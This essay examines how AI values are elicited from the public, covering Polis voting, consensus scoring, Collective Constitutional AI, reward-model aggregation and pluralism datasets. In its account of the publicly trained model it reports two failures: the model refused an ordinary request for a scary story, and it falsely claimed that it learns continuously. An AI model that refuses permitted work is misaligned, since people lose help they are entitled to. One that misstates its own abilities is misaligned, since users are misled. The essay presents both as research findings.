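# One public or several: aggregated and parallel deliberation in choosing the values of AI systems

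## The choice between one public and several

Value elicitation means asking people what they want an AI system to do or respect, and recording the answers in a form developers can use. Some developers of AI chatbots, and some researchers who study these systems, put such questions to members of the public and turn the answers into written rules or training data that shape what a language model does. The organisers have to decide whether the participants make up one public or several. In aggregated elicitation, they treat everyone as a single public and combine all the input into one result. In parallel deliberation, they hold several discussions of the same matter, each within a distinct community, before combining any results, if they combine them at all.

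### How a language model acquires values

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In later training, developers decide whether the model should refuse a dangerous request, take sides in a political argument or correct a user's mistake, because learning to predict text does not settle these questions.

One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with comparisons. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score, higher where labellers would probably prefer it. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Behind the scores lies an assumption that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss under the name of Boltzmann rationality: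 people choose noisily, and the probability that they pick an option rises exponentially with its value to them. For two responses A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and with the noise parameter set to one, this gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

When the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that labellers will pick A about 73% of the time.

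As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, developers usually ask labellers whether a response meets stated criteria, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than asking for their own tastes. *Desired behaviors*, a study of how ethics entered machine learning, traces the best-known set of criteria to a 2021 paper from the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" because the words were simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what they wanted. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the set with small changes.

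Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, puts the criteria into a constitution, a written list of principles that developers train a language model to follow. A principle typically has the form "Choose the response that is more X". The model produces pairs of responses, and an AI system, instead of a human labeller, applies the principle and picks one from each pair. People can still give feedback directly, and the models trained this way in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) also learned helpfulness from human feedback. But much of the human judgement moves from comparing a great many pairs to writing a few dozen sentences. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers have mostly written these by consulting legal and subject experts, adapting documents such as the UN's declaration of human rights, asking the public, or in some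 cases going by instinct.

So both methods need somebody's judgement. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes this argument about any technique that learns values from examples. The developer still has to choose whose conduct the examples show and whether to leave out people who behave in clearly unethical ways. The developer cannot settle this by collecting more data about what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken about what they ought to do.

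### Fair procedure among people who disagree

Gabriel argues against trying to find the true moral theory and build it into AI systems. The leading theories, at least in the Western traditions, all have strongly counterintuitive consequences in some known cases or leave too much undetermined. Even someone who became confident in one of them would have no reliable way to convince everyone else, since reasonable people hold different views about how to live. (The political philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism.) Building the theory into AI systems anyway would impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could amount to domination. Gabriel therefore asks whether there is a fair way to decide which principles AI should follow when people disagree about morality.

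Gabriel's answer draws on political theory about the state. Free and equal people can keep their differing values and still live under common rules, as long as they agree on principles for a particular subject. Each may accept the principles for their own reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are a candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for them. Gabriel also considers what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. He expects them to want safety, probably human control, and perhaps special concern for the worst off. People could also settle the matter by adding up their actual views, or by voting and discussion.

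All of these have problems, as Gabriel acknowledges. He cites a review that found 84 AI ethics documents converged on words such as "transparency" and "fairness" but disagreed over what the words meant and to whom they applied, so agreement of this kind may be mostly verbal. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in writing the documents. Any purely procedural answer also faces the difficulty that past societies accepted serious injustices, which a perfectly even-handed poll of their members might well have endorsed. Gabriel wants a process that can cope with widespread moral error, though he does not say how it would.

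This still leaves a standard for judging processes. In Gabriel's account, a fair process gives no party an arbitrary advantage and includes the reasoned opinions of everyone willing to cooperate. Huang and colleagues appeal to this standard when they defend their method by saying that every participant has an equal ability to express views and vote. Equal votes meet part of the standard, but whether they meet all of it depends on what people are voting on and who decided that.

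### Publics, deliberation and framing

A public is a set of people who are treated, or treat themselves, as a unit with a shared stake in a question. The word is often used in the singular, as if each country had only one. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) recounts why scholars of communication stopped assuming this. Jürgen Habermas had described a "public sphere" that arose in eighteenth-century Europe, where private citizens met to debate matters of common concern. Critics replied that it had excluded women and workers, among others, and the philosopher Nancy Fraser wrote of counterpublics, in which members of a subordinated group talk among themselves and form their own account of their needs. The paper also draws on John Dewey's view that a public forms when an issue brings strangers together, rather than existing as a fixed group before anyone consults it.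 On that view, an organiser who recruits a sample of adults and asks them a question is partly creating a public.

Deliberation is discussion in which participants give reasons, hear other people's reasons and may change their views. Voting on statements does not count by itself. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) likewise distinguishes taking a detailed snapshot of public opinion from exchanging arguments.

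The contrast with aggregation lies in what happens to preferences. Aggregation takes them as given and looks for a rule to combine them. Its best-known theoretical support is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out before criticising its use. Assume that every person, and the AI system as well, has preferences that obey the standard axioms of expected utility; that people share the same beliefs about the facts; and that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the system does too. Then the system's utility for an outcome $x$ must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

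$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

How to set the weights is still an open question. Harsanyi argued for equal weights because a chooser who might turn out to be anyone should count everyone equally.

Real preferences often don't meet the assumptions. Gabriel notes that people's rankings are frequently inconsistent, and that even consistent rankings can be hard to combine. In an example that goes back to Condorcet, one person ranks three policies A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting on pairs produces no overall winner. Kenneth Arrow and others later proved that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking violates some condition that seems mild.

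Deliberation treats people's preferences as open to change. Shen and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Officials may care most about its overall accuracy, and defendants about how often it wrongly labels someone a risk. A vote would count the supporters of each view, while a discussion lets each side ask the other why it cares. They may then find a measure more acceptable to both, or still disagree but with their reasons stated. Shen and colleagues do not make consensus the goal. Bergman and colleagues expect deliberation to help people understand their own preferences better by exposing them to perspectives that surveys and votes rarely reveal. That is an empirical claim, and so is the worry that discussion changes people's minds for worse reasons, such as deference to the most confident speaker.

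Deliberation also has two weaknesses compared with voting, according to *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023): it does not scale easily, and it comes with no guarantees about its outcome. Online systems can gather responses from large numbers of people, but *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) points out that they do so by giving up the richness of open conversation and restricting what participants can do.

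Both approaches start from a framing, which is the way someone poses a question, including what counts as the problem, which answers are possible and which kinds of reason are admitted. Fish and colleagues cite the Brexit referendum, which in their description offered voters the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Intermediate arrangements might have had much more support, but nobody could vote for them. The wording can also affect which kind of preference people express. In a hypothetical case from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are sincere, but they don't show whether users think the model should do this, taking the writers' claims into account. No method of counting can recover that judgment, because nobody asked for it. People in a discussion can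 at least object to the question, if the moderator lets them and someone notices the problem.

### Two choices that are easy to confuse

"One public or several" can refer to the participants or to the output. An organiser can bring everyone into one pool or keep communities apart, and can aim for one result or several. These two choices are separate, and all four combinations exist.

Huang and colleagues drew a single constitution from a sample of US adults. Fish and colleagues also used a single sample, but had a language model distil the answers into a set of statements representing different opinions. Bergman and colleagues met four communities separately and merged what they heard into one list of rules. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that also worked on Collective Constitutional AI, ran *Community Models*, in which each community wrote a constitution for its own model.

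| | One result | Several results |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants together** | Collective Constitutional AI: one constitution | Generative social choice: five statements |
| **Participants apart** | STELA: one ruleset | Community Models: a model per community |

"Together" here means that the organisers pooled the participants, not that the participants talked to each other. In Collective Constitutional AI, people submitted statements and voted on other people's, but did not discuss them with each other. Huang and colleagues describe Polis, the software they used, as a platform for online deliberation, but they also list deliberation between participants among the improvements they would like to see. The participants in generative social choice answered a survey. Even in Community Models, the members of each community proposed principles and voted on them. Of the four, only STELA was built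 around live conversation.

This limits what anyone can learn by comparing the rows. STELA's rules differ from those of a pooled vote, but its organisers kept the groups apart, had people talk, and recruited from particular communities, so the difference could come from any of these three choices.

Gabriel doubts that it is enough to align AI with the principles of each society in which it operates. Some societies endorse oppressive practices, and even decent societies come into conflict when each follows its own sense of what is right. AI may also be a global technology that cannot be divided between societies, much as the Internet kept certain design principles despite governments' efforts to localise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea of one system serving all of humanity. They propose many systems, each following norms that its stakeholders have agreed for its role. The technical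 part of Gabriel's doubt looks weaker now than in 2020, at least for chatbots. CIP applies a community's constitution when the model answers, without retraining, so a separate version is easy to make. His moral reasons still apply however easy that becomes, because a community can write principles that harm outsiders or some of its own members. A plan for many systems therefore still needs some minimum standards that apply to all of them.

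A single constitution could include several views. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that it might define a range of acceptable responses and specify which perspectives must appear within that range. However, a user who asks for a yes or a no will still get one answer.

Disagreement can also disappear well before that. If 60 out of 100 labellers always prefer response A and 40 always prefer B, a reward model using the formula above fits a gap of about 0.4 between the scores. It fits the same gap if all 100 are undecided and pick A six times in ten, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the labellers firmly disagree or are each unsure. One remedy, which *CALMA* (2025) credits to Prabhakaran and colleagues, is to keep each annotator's labels instead of combining them into a total. When the output is a list of principles, disagreement can be lost when someone sets the threshold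 for inclusion or decides that two differently worded rules mean the same thing. It can be lost even earlier if people drop a view in discussion before anyone writes it down, or if the framing never let them state it. For each process in the table, we can therefore ask at which stage the differences between participants disappear and who decides that they should.

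## Voting on statements in a single public

For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected and scored participants' votes with Polis, an open-source web application that governments and civic groups had used for years before anyone applied it to language models. The software sorts participants into opinion groups, and a formula then combines the groups' votes. How such a process treats a minority depends mostly on these two calculations.

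### How Polis collects votes

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports that organisers have used Polis in thousands of conversations connected with policy-making, and that Taiwan, Singapore and Finland have adopted it nationally. A conversation starts with an open question. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 2018, organisers asked residents what should change to improve life in the area, and about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents took part. Organisers usually also write some seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on.

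Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Anyone who finds a view missing can add a statement, and others then vote on it. Moderators remove statements that are abusive, off topic or too similar to existing ones. Participants cannot reply to statements. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that a pattern in such votes is not a consensus reached by talking.

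Few participants vote on everything, so the software has to choose what to show them. It draws the next statement at random, but with unequal chances. For a statement $c$, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the weight as

$$\text{Priority}(c)=\left[P_{\text{agree}}(c)\,\bigl(1-P_{\text{pass}}(c)\bigr)\,\bigl(1+E(c)\bigr)\,\bigl(1+2^{\,3-N(c)/5}\bigr)\right]^2$$

$P_{\text{agree}}$ and $P_{\text{pass}}$ are the estimated shares of all voters who agree with the statement or pass on it. $E$ is large for statements that help tell participants apart. $N$ is the number of votes so far, and the last factor falls from 9 towards 1 as votes come in, which gives new statements a chance. The weighting is meant to make good use of people's time, but a side effect is that unpopular statements collect votes slowly. Because of the square, a statement with 20% agreement has one sixteenth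 the weight of a statement with 80% agreement, all else being equal.

### Sorting participants into opinion groups

The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells in a large conversation are empty, and the software fills each empty cell with the average of the votes on that statement. If 60 people agree, 10 disagree and 10 pass, the average is (60 − 10)/80, or 0.625, and everyone who did not vote on the statement gets 0.625. Someone who voted on few statements therefore looks like an average participant. The software drops people with fewer than seven votes, and partly corrects for the effect among the others by moving those with fewer votes further from the centre.

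With 275 statements, each participant is a point in a 275-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which participants differ most. It then finds a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Polis keeps only these two directions, which gives a flat map where people who vote alike are close together.

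The last step is k-means clustering. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres on the map. It then assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which is high when participants are close to their own group and far from the others. The software never uses the participants' identities or the meaning of the statements.

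*Opinion Groups*, a page from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, says there is no single right way to find such groups. It says k-means is very limited in the patterns it can detect compared with newer methods, but defends it as predictable and easy to interpret.

A 2015 consultation in Taiwan used this method to ask whether Uber should operate there. 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained after moderation and after the software dropped people who had cast few votes. The participants fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against. The first direction captured 22% of the variation in the votes and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. Small and colleagues still found statements that both groups supported, such as a requirement for drivers to carry liability insurance. Wording mattered, since the group against Uber tended to reject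 the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

### The group-aware consensus score

To find such common ground automatically, Polis gives every statement a group-aware consensus score. It first estimates, for each opinion group $g$, the probability that a member agrees. If $n_g$ members voted on the statement and $a_g$ of them agreed, the estimate is $(a_g+1)/(n_g+2)$. The score is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

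$$C=\prod_{g}\frac{a_g+1}{n_g+2}$$

As the Computational Democracy Project explains, the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted, and prevent a division by zero. They make almost no difference once a group has cast hundreds of votes. A pass increases $n_g$ but not $a_g$, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

The score lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't a percentage, and its meaning changes with the number of groups. A statement that 90% of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four, because each added group is another factor to multiply. A fixed pass mark is therefore stricter when the software finds more groups.

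### Who took part in Collective Constitutional AI

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, matching the adult population by age, gender, income and geography, but the company's tools did not let them match by race. They invited only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had also read news about it in the past four months, because pilots without this screening had produced more spam. They did not expect the screening to bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than having recently both read and talked about generative AI. The screening left out people who paid little attention to AI, though they may also use chatbots or be affected by other people's use of them.

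The instructions told participants that the researchers would use the rules to direct a chatbot's behaviour. Each person had to vote on 30 statements, or on all the available ones if there were fewer, before adding any. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. (The published figures do not quite fit together. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person where the totals imply 38, and the two opinion groups they report, with 708 and 386 members, add up to more than 1,002.)

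Moderation reduced the 1,127 statements to 275. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive statements, and statements that they judged irrelevant or could not understand. They rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could. Many of these decisions were probably uncontroversial, but some depended on a view about what a constitution is for. For instance, the researchers deleted "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. This was reasonable as a forecast of what training could achieve, but it meant that nobody voted on whether an AI system ought to report crimes if it could.

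The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them modelled on Anthropic's existing constitution. In pilots without seeds, participants had often been confused and proposed things outside the scope. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference to the result, because there were so many other statements and only the first voters were especially likely to see the seeds. There is some reason to doubt this, since the wording of at least nine seeds is recognisable in the final constitution, including those against torture, slavery and cruelty and against threatening or aggressive behaviour. Five of the nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Participants voted for them, so this is not evidence of manipulation, but some of the overlap between the two constitutions came from the seeds.

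### From 275 statements to 75 principles

The software found two opinion groups. Group-aware consensus scores for the statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarisation index for each statement, which is one minus the absolute difference between the share of voters who agreed and the share who disagreed. The index runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. Its median was 0.25, the value for a statement with 85% agreeing, 10% disagreeing and 5% passing. The researchers conclude that participants largely agreed on how chatbots should behave, and suggest that public input could bridge partisan divides.

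That conclusion depends a good deal on what people were voting on. Few would object to an AI that is respectful or truthful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse the same general principle but disagree about how to apply it. Examples of model behaviour might have revealed such disagreements, but participants saw none.

The researchers chose a cut-off to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, not from a view about how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they thought a constitution of similar length and density was less likely to cause trouble in training. This put the threshold at a score of 0.723. With two groups, a statement could pass if about 85% of each group agreed, or if one group was unanimous and 72% of the other agreed. A statement with very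 few votes could not pass even if all of them were in favour, because the added 1 and 2 lower its score. Four votes in favour from each group, with none against, give a score of only 0.69.

Two researchers separately divided the statements into ideas, and three then merged the duplicates, settling their differences by discussion. They rewrote each idea in the form that Constitutional AI requires, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting 75 principles counted equally in training, although Huang and colleagues note that some probably mattered more to people than others. The researchers set no rule for conflicts between principles and left these trade-offs to the model. For example, under one principle the model should choose the response most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", while under others it should choose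 the least harmful response or the one that least promotes extreme beliefs.

Some proposals failed because few people supported them, such as the suggestions that AI should have emotions, should not give advice, or should be an ordained minister. Others failed because the two groups disagreed. Huang and colleagues cite two opposing seed statements, one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and one that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had marked eight of the 21 seeds as potentially controversial, and only the one about conspiracy theories has any counterpart in the final text. That text contains nothing about prioritising marginalised communities, correcting historical injustices, protecting free speech even when the content is offensive, supporting democracy, or respecting non-Western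 perspectives. Anthropic's own constitution has four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised societies.

With these statements dropped, a user can still ask the model whether liberty should give way to the common good, but its answer will depend on the rest of its training. Collective Constitutional AI went straight from the vote to the training data, whereas in the usual Polis process people would have discussed the disagreements further. The Computational Democracy Project describes organisers handing both the consensus statements and the divisive ones to a dialogue among stakeholders, citizens or decision-makers, and in Taiwan face-to-face meetings took place between the online vote and the law.

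### The public constitution and the model trained on it

By the researchers' rough count, half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public version puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. More than half of its principles describe behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's text concentrates on behaviour to avoid. The public constitution has no close match for Anthropic's principles against giving an impression of medical authority or saying things unsuitable for children. Some of its principles are hard to apply, such as choosing the response that is "most worthwhile" or has "the least jealousy towards humans".

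Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts and the random seeds. To check their training, they also tested Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic released in 2023.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, knowledge and language understanding (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
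| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The first two rows show that the public constitution cost the model essentially nothing in capability. The Elo ratings come from human raters, who talked to two models at once and picked the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The difference in helpfulness is well within the margin of error. The difference in harmlessness is just statistically significant and favours Anthropic's constitution, although on the usual Elo scale a gap of 22 points means only that raters would prefer that model about 53% of the time. (The paper's own table calls this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding; its text treats the score as harmlessness.)

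The clearest difference appeared on the Bias Benchmark for QA, a test that poses questions without enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The public model was less biased than the other in all nine categories, and the drop was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability. The emphasis on impartiality could also have contributed, because a model that readily declines to judge will do well on questions that give no basis for judging. A test of political opinions provides some support for this. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, which the researchers attributed to more frequent refusals to give an opinion.

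The public model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landings took place, while the other model answered that it had no view. But some principles had odd effects. One principle in the public constitution favors the response that is "least scary", and the model trained on it refused a request for a very scary story. Another favors responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered that it learned continuously and grew smarter with more data, while the other model answered, more accurately, that its training had fixed its knowledge. The people who voted for learning from mistakes presumably did not want the model to exaggerate its abilities.

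Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether either model follows its constitution. Two of them wrote the comparison prompts after reading both constitutions, to find cases where the models would diverge. They also trained both models on the same harmful prompts, although prompts suited to the public principles might have brought out larger differences. The experiment shows that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, but it is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is what the participants had in mind.

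Anthropic did not switch Claude to the public constitution when it announced the experiment. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, cites a newspaper report from October 2023 that Claude still had the constitution Anthropic had written. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) write in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of decision-makers still typically make the consequential design choices across the industry.

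### Is it majority rule?

Caputo objects that the process amounts to "a kind of rule by the majority", because principles chosen by most participants would govern the model in all cases, even for users who reject them. As evidence, he points to statements on which the two opinion groups strongly disagreed and, in his account, the majority won. He names one about prioritising marginalised communities and another about putting the collective good above individual preferences.

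The formula does not support this. Suppose that 95% of the 708 people in the larger group agreed with a statement, but only 20% of the 386 in the smaller one did. Overall, 69% of people would support it, enough to win an ordinary majority vote. Its group-aware consensus score would be 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.19, far below the threshold of 0.723. No statement could pass without the agreement of at least 72% of each group. The larger group may have outvoted the smaller one on the two statements that Caputo names, but neither is among the 75 principles.

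In effect, each opinion group has a veto. This protects a group from principles it dislikes, but the group cannot obtain a principle that other groups oppose, however much it needs it. Part of Caputo's objection still applies, because up to 28% of a group may decline to agree with a principle that passes, and the model would apply it to them as well. Caputo raises the possibility of letting people set the values of the AI system they use, though he recognises that ruling over dissenters is a weakness of all democracy.

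There is a more serious difficulty, which concerns minorities that are not opinion groups. Consider a constructed example in which 1,000 people vote on a statement. The software has sorted them into group A, with 600 people, of whom 552 agree, and group B, with 400, of whom 350 agree. The score is

$$\frac{553}{602}\times\frac{351}{402}\approx 0.92\times 0.87\approx 0.80$$

The statement passes comfortably. Now suppose that group B includes a community of 30 people who have a particular stake in the matter, and that only 2 of them agree. Their 28 refusals are already in the calculation, where they pull group B down slightly. If the software had recognised the community as a third group, B would have 370 members, with 348 agreeing, and the score would be

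$$\frac{553}{602}\times\frac{349}{372}\times\frac{3}{32}\approx 0.92\times 0.94\times 0.09\approx 0.08$$

The statement has gone from clear acceptance to near the bottom of the list without any change in the votes, because the score protects only the groups that the clustering finds.

Polis could find this community if its members voted differently from everyone else on many statements, but several features of the method make that hard. When a share $p$ of the voters differs from the rest by an amount $d$ on some statement, the difference contributes $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variation in the votes, and the map keeps only the two directions with the most variation. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 for a split of 60 to 40 but about 0.03 for a community of 3%, so an equally sharp disagreement contributes about an eighth as much. The votes are also sparse. If all 38,252 votes in Collective Constitutional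 AI fell on the 275 moderated statements, each statement received about 139 on average, and a community of 3% of the participants would have supplied about four of those. For the members who did not vote, the software would have filled in the average opinion of everyone else. The community would also have to stand out more clearly than any other division among the participants, since Polis never reports more than five groups and in this case reported two.

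The polarisation index would not have revealed the problem either. If everyone who withheld agreement in the example disagreed, the statement would have 902 votes for and 98 against, giving an index of about 0.20. The median statement in Collective Constitutional AI has a higher index, so this one would appear less divisive.

An organiser who knew which participants belonged to the community could calculate its level of agreement separately and see the problem. Huang and colleagues had no data on race. They chose not to use the demographic data they did have, partly to protect participants' privacy and partly to avoid claiming that their data represented particular groups. They also say that analysing results by demographic group could be very valuable for ensuring that marginalised people are adequately represented.

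## Surveys and comparisons of responses

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on general statements about how a chatbot should behave. Other projects show people several responses to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. Each person answers alone, without hearing anyone else's reasons. Software then combines the answers using a method that amounts to a voting rule, though it looks like routine statistics.

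### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model converts the scores of two responses into the probability that a person will choose one over the other. To train a reward model, developers take the choices people made and search for the scores that would make those choices most probable. Because each response has only one score, disagreement between labellers counts as noise, even when they want different things.

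Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the training data. The labeller's identity is one example, since developers usually combine everyone's choices anonymously. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses equally likely to be compared, the scores learned from these choices rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule under which a candidate earns a point for each rival it beats on each ballot.

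Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of people who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. (Siththaranjan and colleagues define the Borda count as an average instead of a total, which gives the same order.) The reason lies in how the software fits the scores. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer response $a$ to response $b$, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for every response $a$,

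$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}}=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

The left side is the total that the scores predict, and the right side is the total from the table. A response with a higher total must therefore get a higher score. If C's score is set at 0, B's is about 1.55 and A's is about 1.24. With these scores, the reward model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% would.

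B may well be the better compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. But whoever picks the responses can change the winner even if everyone's preferences stay the same. If the developers had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40 and received the higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, if just over a third of the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Labellers rarely know enough about each other's answers to try this, but an organised group might.

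Comparisons can also mislead because they record which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather not. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit by reading about the grant and the other 20% gain ten, the average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user, but the reward model learns to leave the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number of them.

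If developers know which group each labeller belongs to, they can train a separate reward model for each group. In the example with three responses, the majority would then get A and the minority B, so everyone would get their first choice. But the developers must also know which group each later user belongs to, and they still need a default for users they know nothing about.

### Raters with known backgrounds: PRISM

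Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded some of the hidden context by linking every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, including samples of 300 from the UK and 300 from the US that roughly matched the census. Participants filled in a survey about their background and values and wrote their own instructions for an AI system. They then had up to six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something people in their community or country disagree about.

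Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The slider captures how strongly someone prefers an answer, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's.

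In the survey, participants mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were divided over whether it should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and answers spread across the scale. Their importance ratings correlated only weakly with how they later rated the models. The design of the task may partly explain the weak correlation, but if it holds more generally, a constitution and a set of comparisons drawn from the same people could produce noticeably different models.

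The ranking of the 21 models depended on who did the rating and what they talked about. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. A Mistral model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and a Llama model dropped seven among those from Asia. Zephyr did well in conversations on controversial subjects and poorly in those with no set theme. With only 100 raters, chance alone could put almost any of the top ten models first.

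Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a few people choose one model for the whole population. They drew groups of raters at random, took each group's favourite model, and checked how the other participants had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population rated poorly. In the US sample, groups of 100 men generally made worse choices for the population than groups of 100 people of all genders. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to make better choices than representative groups, judged by the population's average rating, but those choices left non-white participants worse off.

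No model won a majority. In the US sample, participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when it was one of the four offered. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because chance alone would give 25%, and a model can beat each of its rivals in one-to-one comparisons without getting half the choices among four.

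PRISM's participants are also less varied than one might expect from a sample covering 75 countries. Everyone spoke English and worked for an online research platform, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. PRISM is still unusual in linking ratings to detailed profiles. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised training, used it because few other datasets have the features such training requires.

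### A wider choice of responses: Community Alignment

Even a varied group of raters can't express a preference for a response they aren't shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model hardly ever produces the religious reply, the comparisons won't show that anyone wanted it.

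To measure the problem, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. One response came from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a known dimension of human values. For the analysis, they used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

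In every country, people's choices spread widely along both dimensions. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 leading models in English, and nearly all the models came out as secular and self-expressive. By the researchers' measure, these responses matched the preferences of 41% of people. That figure counts everyone who scored at least as secular and at least as self-expressive as the lowest model scores on each dimension, so it is not a satisfaction rate. The participants also chose among responses selected to differ, while the models answered freely, which may have widened the gap between people and models. The gap was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

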